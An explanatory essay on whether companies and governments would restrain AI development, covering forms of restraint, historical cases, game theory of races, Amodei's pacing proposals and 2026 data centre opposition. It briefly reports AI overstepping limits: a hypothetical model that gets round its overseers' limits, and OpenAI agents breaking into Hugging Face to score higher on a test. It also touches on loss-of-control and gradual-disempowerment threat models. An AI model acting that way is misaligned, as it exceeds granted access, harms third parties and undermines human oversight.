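# Would society hold AI back if its rollout threatened what people value?

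## What holding AI back would mean and who would have to do it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and other data. These models write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks alone. Each new model can do more than the last, and some of its abilities threaten things people care about. Suppose a company has just finished training a model. Tests show that it could take over much of the work that customers now pay staff to do, and that it finds flaws in other firms' software faster than those firms can repair them. They also show that it can piece together a stranger's private life from scattered public information, and that it sometimes gets round the limits its overseers set. The company could hold the model back, but releasing it would earn a great deal of money, and a rival will probably have something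 similar within months. A government that learns of the model can block the release, attach conditions or allow it, and other governments will decide for themselves.

Restraint means choosing not to build, release or use a technology, or doing so later or more narrowly, because of harm it may cause. Whether companies and governments would accept it for AI depends partly on people who already see reasons both to build AI and to hold it back. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) weighed the loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption against the hope of curing most major diseases within five to ten years. He argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would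 be reckless.

### Forms of restraint and what they cost

Some ways of holding AI back cost developers little money. For example, a developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and sell everything else as before. These refusals annoy some honest security researchers and biologists.

Releasing a model only to selected users costs a company more, because for a while it gives up the mass market and has only a few paying customers. The company with the flaw-finding model, for example, might release it first to the firms that maintain widely used software, so they can fix flaws before attackers have anything as good.

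A company that delays a release earns nothing from outside customers on that product until the delay ends. Medicine routinely accepts such delays, even when people die waiting. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people died while covid vaccines went through the proper trials. Unlike a vaccine maker, an AI company can use an unreleased model in its own work, a practice known as internal deployment, and can use it to help develop the next model. The company's abilities can therefore keep growing during what looks to the public like a pause.

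Delaying training closes that gap, since nobody can misuse, steal or build on a model that hasn't been trained. The company falls behind its competitors, though, because every later model is delayed too. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The most demanding form is a moratorium, which halts a whole kind of work for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, organised one in the 1970s and followed it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. A moratorium that covers every competitor leaves their relative positions unchanged, but a competitor that stops alone loses ground to the others.

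Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws to slow the growth of AI abilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. He calls this pacing, and it stops short of a moratorium. The laws would include speed limits against a runaway cycle in which AI models build better AI models, and power to block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

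### Restraint and plain prudence

Plenty of possible machines never get built because nobody wants them, such as Grace's example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads. A firm that drops a product because it would lose money is being prudent, but that doesn't show whether the firm would give up a very profitable one. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects the informative cases, in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology but left it alone because of downsides that would not fall directly on them. The downsides it counts include ethical objections, risks to people who have no recourse, and even risks the decision-maker does not believe in, where the pressure must have come from somebody else.

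Job losses fit this pattern well, because the company collects the revenue while the harm falls on the people whose work the model now does. Loss of control fits it badly, because a model that nobody can control endangers its makers along with everyone else. Grace argues that someone sure enough that a powerful AI would kill everybody gives up nothing by declining to build it. But Grace also sees that this reasoning can fail, since the makers may be wrong about the danger, or the harm may come long after the fame and money. So whether refusing to build is prudence or a real sacrifice depends on what the developer believes about the risk.

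Law and reputation also affect how much restraint is in a company's own interest. A court that makes a company pay for the harm it does gives it a financial reason to avoid that harm. In his critique *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi, who wants far more caution than Amodei does, agrees with him that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, and that liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a company can pay no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid a catastrophe.

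Responsible practices can also help a company recruit. Amodei asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a race to the top. It may well improve conduct across the industry, but a safeguard that attracts talented staff partly serves the company's business interests, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if caution brought no such benefit.

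### Four steps, any of which can fail

For society to hold AI back, someone has to notice the danger, and enough people with power have to agree that it is real and act on it. The limits they set then have to hold even when someone has a strong reason to break them.

Noticing a problem is hard when the evidence belongs to the companies. In the autumn of 2026, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. One sceptic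 quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Companies also decide whether to grant access like METR's.

People who do look at the evidence disagree. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking in a personal capacity, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones adds that most of the AI safety community expects such extreme risks to be a few years away, and that many of the premises remain hotly contested. Agreement among experts is also not enough if the people who could impose a limit don't share it. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary by Alberto from September 2026, recounts the response when Amodei called for a slower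 pace that month. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump refused and Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

People can also believe that AI is dangerous without acting on that belief. Grace wrote in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, and found that people were often already convinced of the risk but had not changed what they did. Their inaction can be consistent with their beliefs, since a researcher may think that the benefits outweigh the risk or that one resignation would change nothing.

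Grace cites human gene editing as an example of a limit that holds. Someone in China went to prison for using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies, and countries still barely pursue the technology. Zvi doubts that paper rules on AI would hold as well. According to Zvi, Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy a California law, SB 53, and kept a separate one that actually governs its conduct, so a less willing company could easily satisfy a reporting rule without changing what it does.

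### Who could act

Researchers can decline to do certain work, agree on precautions, or withhold results, as the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues did in the 1940s to keep their nuclear research from helping Germany. Companies decide which models to train and whom to sell them to. Investors can withhold money and customers can buy elsewhere, though both depend on knowing what happens inside the company. Chip makers and the governments that control chip exports can limit the computing power available for training.

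Courts mostly act after the harm, by making someone pay damages. Regulators can demand tests beforehand if a legislature has given them the power. Countries can agree on limits that none of them would keep alone. Measures that bind more parties tend to take longer. A company can stop its own project within a day, but a treaty that also binds its rivals may take years.

Grace objects to discussing limits on AI as if "we" were the United States or a small circle of safety researchers. If the United States is willing to pass limits but fears that China would press ahead, then China is well placed to propose a mutual slowdown. Not every limit needs a central agreement, since countries with similar interests may write similar rules separately.

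### Why rivals matter: two games

Restraint can be unilateral, where one company or country holds back whatever its rivals do, or coordinated, where several rivals hold back, each relying on the others to do the same. Which kind could work depends on what each party gains by going ahead. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. The classic arms race works this way. A country that builds weapons can dominate a rival that has none and avoid being dominated by a rival that has them. Both countries therefore build, and both end up poorer and no safer. Promises do little to prevent this, because each side gains by breaking them even when it trusts the other completely. Only something that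 changes what each side gains, such as a penalty, will stop the race.

In a trust game, each party prefers to do what the other does, whether that is holding back or going ahead. Grace turns the arms race into a trust game by adding a serious chance that building destroys everyone, including the builder. If your rival holds back, building would create a danger that does not yet exist, and the prize is not worth that risk. If your rival goes ahead, the danger exists anyway, and holding back only means you lose. It is therefore stable for both to wait, and also stable for both to race. Which happens depends on what each party expects of the other, so communication matters a great deal, as does verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping to a limit.

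Which game the players are in depends on how dangerous they think AI is. If they think disaster is unlikely enough, Grace's trust game turns back into an arms race, and if they think it is nearly certain, nobody wants to build, whatever the others do. Rivals may also disagree about the danger. A company that fears catastrophe can be in a trust game with a competitor who sees only a market to win, and it would then be a mistake for the company to hold back in the expectation that its competitor will too.

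Both pictures leave out people who are affected by a release but don't make the decision. If a release harms only workers or bystanders, two competing companies may both be happy to go ahead, and an agreement between them won't help. Outsiders such as courts, regulators and voters would have to stop them.

### The position in December 2026

METR's best-known measure rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found fast gains that are becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the task length that models complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work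 week. Models lag on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, although the grades on such work have risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Results from inside the companies are also more modest than the chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents, models that work through a task on their own, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the famous charts badly overstate what AI does in real work, and that the gap is widening. Still, the success rate doubled between March and October, which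 is fast by ordinary standards. METR's November assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. If AI's contribution grew large enough, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models, which then do the same.

Amodei estimates, in an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese models. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete slightly more than triples in six months and grows tenfold in twelve. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled away from everyone else and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American position. Zvi also thinks the American lead is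 longer than Amodei estimates. If Alberto and Zvi are right, the leading companies have more time for caution than they admit, though Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to worry about each other.

### Three views

Some people argue that societies often hold back technologies that threaten what they value. Grace lists medical research, nuclear energy and human cloning among the valuable things that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, and concludes that economic forces are weaker than most people think. Others accept that people may want restraint but expect competition to defeat it, since whoever waits loses to whoever does not. Still others argue that holding AI back would do more harm than good, because diseases would go uncured and wealth would not be created, and that people would be right to refuse it.

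One person can hold more than one of these objections. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", infeasible mainly because of rivals and undesirable because of both rivals and the benefits of AI. Zvi wants the two objections kept apart and asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Someone who answers yes objects only that a pause is hard to coordinate, while someone who answers no would reject a pause even if every rival kept to it.

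People who hold these views disagree on questions that evidence can help answer. They disagree about which game the competitors are in, and so whether slowing down can ever serve a competitor's own interest. They read the history of other technologies differently, particularly whether the potential gains were anywhere near as large as those from AI. They also disagree about whether warnings and accidents move people to act before the worst harm or after it, what AI companies and governments do when a limit starts to work against their interests, and whether hostile states could check on each other well enough to slow down together. And they give different weight to what delay would take from the sick and the poor, who may have the most to gain from AI and little say in how fast it comes.

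## The view that societies hold back technologies that threaten them

Many arguments about AI assume that if people can build a technology, somebody eventually will. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a careful version of this idea, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom also described how researchers use the idea to oppose funding cuts in risky fields, arguing that the cuts are futile because someone will always pursue a powerful technology. If they are right, holding AI back can change who builds a dangerous model, or when, but not much else.

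Grace interprets the record differently and thinks the world "barely pursues any technologies". The best evidence comes from valuable technologies that people slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. American drug regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while about 500,000 people a year died of it worldwide. Grace also lists fracking, new recreational drugs and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Precautions also add work to harmless research. When Grace surveyed researchers, ethics review and data-protection rules accounted for perhaps more than half of the effort.

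For decades, regulators blocked trials of a strep A vaccine that might have saved a great many lives. This helps answer an objection from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes. Byrnes expects any attempt to slow AI by regulation to fail, because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases.

People also neglect valuable technologies that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace infers that fairly ordinary obstacles can delay a technology for years. This applies only partly to AI, because penicillin was delayed when hardly anyone was trying to develop it, whereas some of the richest companies in the world are backing AI.

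Grace also objects to treating every nonzero force as unlimited, arguing that a rule can be useful even if it misses one dangerous project, and a delay can be useful even if it can't last forever. A delay of a year or two gives researchers time to work on safety, and gives politics and public opinion time to change, as opinion did within weeks in February 2020. Regulators don't need to understand AI well to cause such a delay, since badly designed rules often slow industries down.

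### Restraint without a treaty

One of Grace's examples is that the whole world coordinates on eating almost no sand, without treaties or inspectors, because people know that eating it is bad for them. If building a powerful AI were likely to kill its builder along with everyone else, people could avoid building it in much the same way. The main task would be to spread good information, though somebody would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

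Shared norms can stop people from doing things they would like to do. Grace thinks Victorian clothes are often more attractive than modern ones, but people who agree with her still don't wear them in the street, because it would look weird. Other norms spread because people fear being shamed for failing to condemn an offender, and these norms can survive even if only a small group believes in the reasons for them. AI researchers might avoid certain projects because their colleagues would think less of them for working on them. Grace believes that caution can spread between countries too, since quite different cultures have become wary of many of the same technologies.

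Neither mechanism fits AI perfectly. Sand harms the person who eats it, but the job losses from a new model fall on other people. Norms about clothing work partly because everyone can see what people wear. A company can train and use a model without outsiders knowing, which gives them much less opportunity to disapprove.

People inside the AI companies also describe their situation in terms closer to the trust game than to the sand case. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the companies with the most capable models warned that AI abilities might grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They added that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines,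 signed because the statement helps to create common knowledge, which means that each company knows the others see the problem and knows that they know. The sand case doesn't require common knowledge, because people can decide not to eat sand without knowing what others think of it.

Grace guessed in 2022, admitting to little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown. Several leaders have since said much of what Grace hoped they would. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the industry might have to pace AI so that society could "harden" against its new abilities. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until companies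 share safety standards. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is small compared with those statements. It is too early to say that Grace was wrong, but agreement among the leaders has so far produced much more talk than delay.

### The cases nobody remembers

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate restraint because they hear less about it than about its failures. History books give a lot of space to dangerous weapons that were built and arms-control agreements that collapsed, while weapons that were proposed but never built usually end up as footnotes. Some abandoned projects left no public record, so nobody today knows they were an option.

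Historians can also misread the cases that did leave a record. If a government gave up a promising weapon because of the risk, later readers may decide that the weapon would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had thought the weapon could work. Maas concludes that there were probably more cases of restraint than we know of, and that people who judge from famous examples will be too pessimistic about restraint.

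Some of the abandoned projects were very ambitious. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon with about 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but it never got past the planning stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended its ten-year AI project, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to develop "machines that think", and moved the money to more practical computing.

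Maas said in online comments that the wider catalogue held about 160 candidate cases, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to AI. Many of the cases still needed a lot more analysis.

The reasons for stopping vary widely. Cost and danger ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Political and bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles. Treaties ended the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas finds that real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure explains the decision only "in a few cases".

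Maas finds this variety encouraging because it means that a technology can fail to appear for many reasons besides being impossible, and that laws, budgets and rivalries between institutions all offer ways to influence its development. But the variety weakens the catalogue as evidence that people hold back technologies that threaten them. A government that cancels a missile because two ministries are quarrelling might well have built it if they had got along, however dangerous it was.

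Most forgotten proposals for technologies were probably just bad ideas, so finding more of them wouldn't show that deliberate restraint is common. To know how often restraint works, someone would also have to count the failed attempts to stop a technology. A list of successes can show that restraint is possible, but not how likely it is for AI.

### Muddling along

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts (2023), argues that stopping AI would not require something as drastic as a global police state, as some people think. Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would all but stop building new nuclear power plants for the next 45 years. That person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship. In fact regulators added requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense, and the rest of the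 economy carried on.

Heninger lists other long pauses that existing institutions have managed, including those on geoengineering research and on trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Such pauses take concerted effort. Most of the evidence covers worldwide pauses of about 50 years, so it is a much weaker guide to whether a ban could last 1,000 years.

Heninger then distinguishes preventing innovation (keeping a technology from being invented) from preventing proliferation (keeping an existing one from spreading). Preventing innovation is much easier. New technology usually comes from a few cities with skilled people, available capital, reliable laws and the prospect of profit, and these clusters are hard to build. When regulation crushes one, the work usually doesn't move to another country. Countries that ignore international rules also tend to be bad at attracting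 innovators. But once a technology exists, other countries can copy the designs, hire people with the right skills and see that it works.

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power both illustrate this view. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, and by Heninger's count only the United States and France developed them independently. Countries building power reactors today still use designs from before 1970. Biological weapons are a harder case for Heninger's view. Heninger points out that the Soviet Union signed treaties against developing them and then developed them anyway.

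Heninger sees three reasons AI might be harder to stop. Researchers can work remotely, finished AI models are easy to move as software, and simple economic models predict enormous gains for whoever adopts powerful AI. Heninger answers that governments can apply the law wherever the researchers live or work. Most proposed rules target the specialised chips needed for training, which are expensive and fairly easy to track, and at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. Policymakers have also heard grand promises about many technologies and can't be sure that AI will bring the predicted gains.

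That last reply is weaker than it was in 2023. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to account for 1.9 per cent of American GDP in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*. Spending isn't the same as benefit, but a politician who holds AI back now risks growth and jobs that already exist.

The presence of strong AI developers in both the United States and China also complicates the argument about clusters. If Chinese developers mostly copy American advances, stopping the American work would slow them too, as Heninger's argument predicts. But if they can make the advances themselves, rules that bind only American companies would leave the Chinese cluster free to continue.

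### Whether the old cases resemble AI

Some of Maas's examples may not be cases of restraint. Maas writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because people saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel thought this explanation very unlikely. The energy a battery can store for its size rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so early electric cars were at a huge technical disadvantage. Gietelink Oldenziel asked for a similar figure for the effect of perceived masculinity on sales.

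Maas's defenders could answer that culture and engineering affect each other. If more people had wanted electric cars, companies might have spent more on batteries and improved them sooner. But nobody gave up electric cars for fear of the harm they would do, and petrol cars were dirtier. Electric cars are an example of a neglected technology. They make the unexamined cases in the catalogue look less secure, but have no bearing on better-documented cases such as the strep A ban.

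Maas concedes a more serious problem. Three features made it easier in the past for one country or institution to give up a technology, and Maas wrote in 2022 that all three were absent or weaker for AI. The first was slow development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. A government could cancel a nuclear-powered aircraft before any customer depended on it, whereas AI companies sell each model and the revenue helps pay for the next one. The second was control by a single institution, which could end the work with one decision. Several companies in at least two countries now build leading AI models. The third was public aversion. AI also lacks many of the features that made it possible for countries to ban certain weapons together.

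Public aversion has grown since then, at least to the data centres where companies train and run their AI models. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) also describes an August survey of registered voters in which only 4 per cent strongly supported a data centre in their area, down from 13 per cent a year earlier. Opposition was strong among both Republicans and Democrats. But many of the objections concern water and electricity, and a company that addresses them can keep building more powerful models.

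In the 2026 post *We can prevent progress*, Grace replies to the doubters partly by objecting that people use "progress" for any increase in knowledge or tools, when the word normally means things getting better. This usage makes declining one dangerous tool sound like giving up on improvement in general. A commenter defending the post thought the real disagreement was over whether warnings about AI could ever persuade enough scientists and politicians. The commenter called pessimism about this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it treats the arguments' failure so far as proof that they cannot succeed.

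### A forecast from 2023 and what came after

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that people would hold AI back as part of a larger forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen for it to arrive by 2043, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these to get a 0.4 per cent chance that all ten would happen.

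One of the ten was that people would not deliberately slow the work after seeing where it was heading. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed a 70 per cent chance of this, because AI would do so much for the economy and for people's lives. They put a 90 per cent chance on early AIs not slowing it themselves, for example by warning people against going further. Together, these estimates imply a 37 per cent chance of a deliberate delay that lasts past 2043, with most of that chance coming from people.

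Their reasons for taking restraint seriously resemble Grace's. They cite biological weapons, human cloning and nuclear power as technologies that people never fully used. They expected the chance of regulation to "rise massively" as AI approached human abilities, because people would fear for their jobs, governments would worry about national security, and a country that was falling behind might try to stop the leader.

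The 30 per cent chance given to human restraint is a guess about whether it would make AGI miss a deadline, though, and is little guide to whether people would give up AI for good. For 2100, the paper puts the chance that regulation would derail transformative AGI at only 10 per cent. Restraint also made little difference to the headline estimate. Without the two steps about deliberate delay, it would rise from 0.4 to about 0.6 per cent, because most of the doubt was about software, computing costs, robots and factories.

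The forecast runs until 2043, but AI has advanced quickly since it was made, and forecasters have moved their dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster expects that by about mid-2028, rather than late 2029 as previously estimated, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. If AI arrives that early, a five-year pause could end long before 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly advised anyone who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their odds that wars, pandemics or depressions would derail it.

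Their prediction that governments would come under pressure to act looks better. In July 2026 New York suspended construction of large data centres for a year, the first such measure by an American state, according to Semafor's *NY enacts data center moratorium*. In November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and opposed the centres in all but one, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. More than 530 American counties and municipalities have restricted or banned building them. Governments have found it harder to agree on limits for the models themselves. In September White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that policymakers around the world were struggling to reach a consensus on Amodei's call for a slower pace.

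The votes may still slow AI down, because companies were already short of computing power. The day after the election, OpenAI's senior leaders discussed whether to lower their expectations for data centre capacity in 2027, according to a person familiar with the conversation. Texas, Georgia and Ohio account for more than 40 per cent of planned American capacity, and all three elected governors who had promised to pause or restrict construction. Many projects that already have approval will go ahead, so the votes would mostly affect later ones.

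## The view that competition defeats restraint

People who expect competition to defeat restraint think that if one company or country refuses to do the work, another will do it. They compare every company and country to an American county that bans data centres, which stops construction only inside its own borders. Many of them also believe that people eventually build whatever they can build, and this broader belief can make the claim about rivals sound more certain than it is.

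### What the completion conjecture claims

The technological completion conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is a more careful version of the broader belief. According to the conjecture, people will obtain every important ability that technology could possibly provide, so long as scientific and technological work does not "effectively cease". Bostrom reasons that knowledge and instruments keep improving, so even a neglected ability eventually takes only a tiny effort to reach. Charles Babbage, for example, conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it.

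That example comes from Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, who also clarifies that the conjecture concerns abilities, such as flight, rather than particular machines. There are so many possible machines that some fairly simple ones must never get built. Sandberg adds that few people need to want an ability, since an individual or a small group may be enough.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some ability might be physically possible but too hard to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while science in general continued. A permanent worldwide ban on powerful AI would be an example of the second, provided nobody reached the same abilities by another route. So the conjecture can't be used to prove that such a ban would fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed that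 it would.

The conjecture also includes no dates. Bostrom allows that funding can bring some abilities sooner than others, and that having an ability doesn't mean anyone will use it. The order can matter a great deal. Sandberg points out that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that struck the New World. Someone who believes the conjecture can therefore support a thirty-year moratorium on powerful AI to allow time to develop protection against it. To show that such a delay is unachievable, one needs an argument about rivals.

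### If one company stops

Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. The next month Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training models that passed a danger threshold unless it could be sure they were safe, Semafor reported. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the new version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how far AI had taken over the work of developing AI. Quartz (2026) reported that the company still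 rejected an immediate pause of its own, on the grounds that a pause by one lab would change who led the field without starting the wider deliberation that was needed.

According to this argument, if one company stops, a rival will build the technology anyway, at about the same time. Whether that is true depends on the rivals. If the nearest rival is years behind, stopping delays the technology by years. If the rival would stop too, nobody takes over the work. And if being ahead is worth little, a company loses little by waiting, and its rivals have less reason to hurry.

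Amodei estimates that American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, which supports the idea that rivals are close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain why leads tend to be short. Each increase in computing power and data may bring a smaller improvement, so the leader has to work harder to advance than a follower does to catch up. A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. The two philosophers put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would keep out the best-resourced state attackers.

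But if the leader stops training, copying can only bring its imitators level with its last model. After that, they have to find and pay for the next advance themselves. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader that stopped would therefore probably delay its rivals as well as itself. Several companies can make advances of their own, so "nearly as fast" may still be right, but Amodei gives no measurement to support it.

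The evidence on whether rivals would stop is mixed. "Elon Musk would never slow down," one sceptic told Scientific American in 2026. Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call for pacing that September, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Companies could still use those abilities to build their next model, so withholding them would not stop the race. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result.

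OpenAI, on the other hand, did pause its model training for a time. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said that the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a leading company will sometimes halt without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI was reacting to its own accident, and it may be less willing to stop in response to Anthropic stopping.

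Leading in AI is worth a great deal, which is easiest to show in money. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the basis of a possible market of $30 trillion. Even a small part of that would be a strong reason to stay ahead. For a government, the prize might be military superiority, which is harder to establish.

Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in that position has an obvious interest in believing that the world is safer with it in front, and each of its competitors can believe the same about itself. If they all act on that belief, none of them stops, even if they would all prefer a slower race. The belief could still be true of any one of them.

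Amodei's own view changed a lot during 2026. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and hoped at most for a slight moderation, made possible by keeping advanced chips from authoritarian countries. By September he was writing that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of badly controlled agents might do. Neither reason concerned the strength of his competitors. He still opposes a pause, and he wants governments to help with the slowdown so that no company has to do it alone. But a higher estimate of the danger was enough to make him try a slowdown he had recently called untenable.

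### Why AI may be harder to hold back than earlier technologies

Sandberg found that past bans on technologies can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which makes AI easier to limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this advantage to fade, because better algorithms and ways of spreading training across many sites will eventually make the big data centres unnecessary. AI already resembles the technologies that bans failed to stop, in that demand is strong and many parties are involved.

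Maas noted that the money also arrives early, so a halt would take away income that AI companies already have. Amodei, whose company has lobbied for limits on chip exports, says that even the simplest measures are hard to put in place because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain at all.

A few firms would collect much of that money. Amodei imagines AI companies and their suppliers together earning about $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes well into the trillions. By comparison, John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, which would be some $600 billion today. Firms with that much at stake have a strong reason to fight a limit, while the people who would benefit from it are scattered and each have less to gain. Governments share some of the firms' interest, because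 data centres already supply a substantial part of American growth. Amodei blames this shared interest for technology companies' reluctance to criticise the government and for the government's hostility to regulating AI. Concentration does make regulation easier in one way, because a regulator has only a few companies to watch.

The abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software, but firms need that same ability to repair their own software. Amodei sees the same problem in defence, where democracies may need AI to resist autocracies, but a government could turn those tools on its own citizens. Those who value these abilities will therefore object to rules that remove them.

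### Harm that builds up without a decision

Once people use a model every day, withdrawing it is harder than withholding it would have been. A hospital that lets a model sort its patients by urgency may gradually lose the nurses who knew how to do it. After that, the hospital can't switch the model off without harming patients, even if it regrets the change. Sandberg mentions a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people affected by a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

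Several recent writers think that people could lose control of their societies in this way. Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the idea its best-known form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, even if every AI system did what its user intended, competition and failures to coordinate would lead people to rely on AI more and more. Power would gradually pass to the systems until institutions no longer responded to human wishes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a more violent ending, in which successive disruptions weaken one part of society after another until they collapse together.

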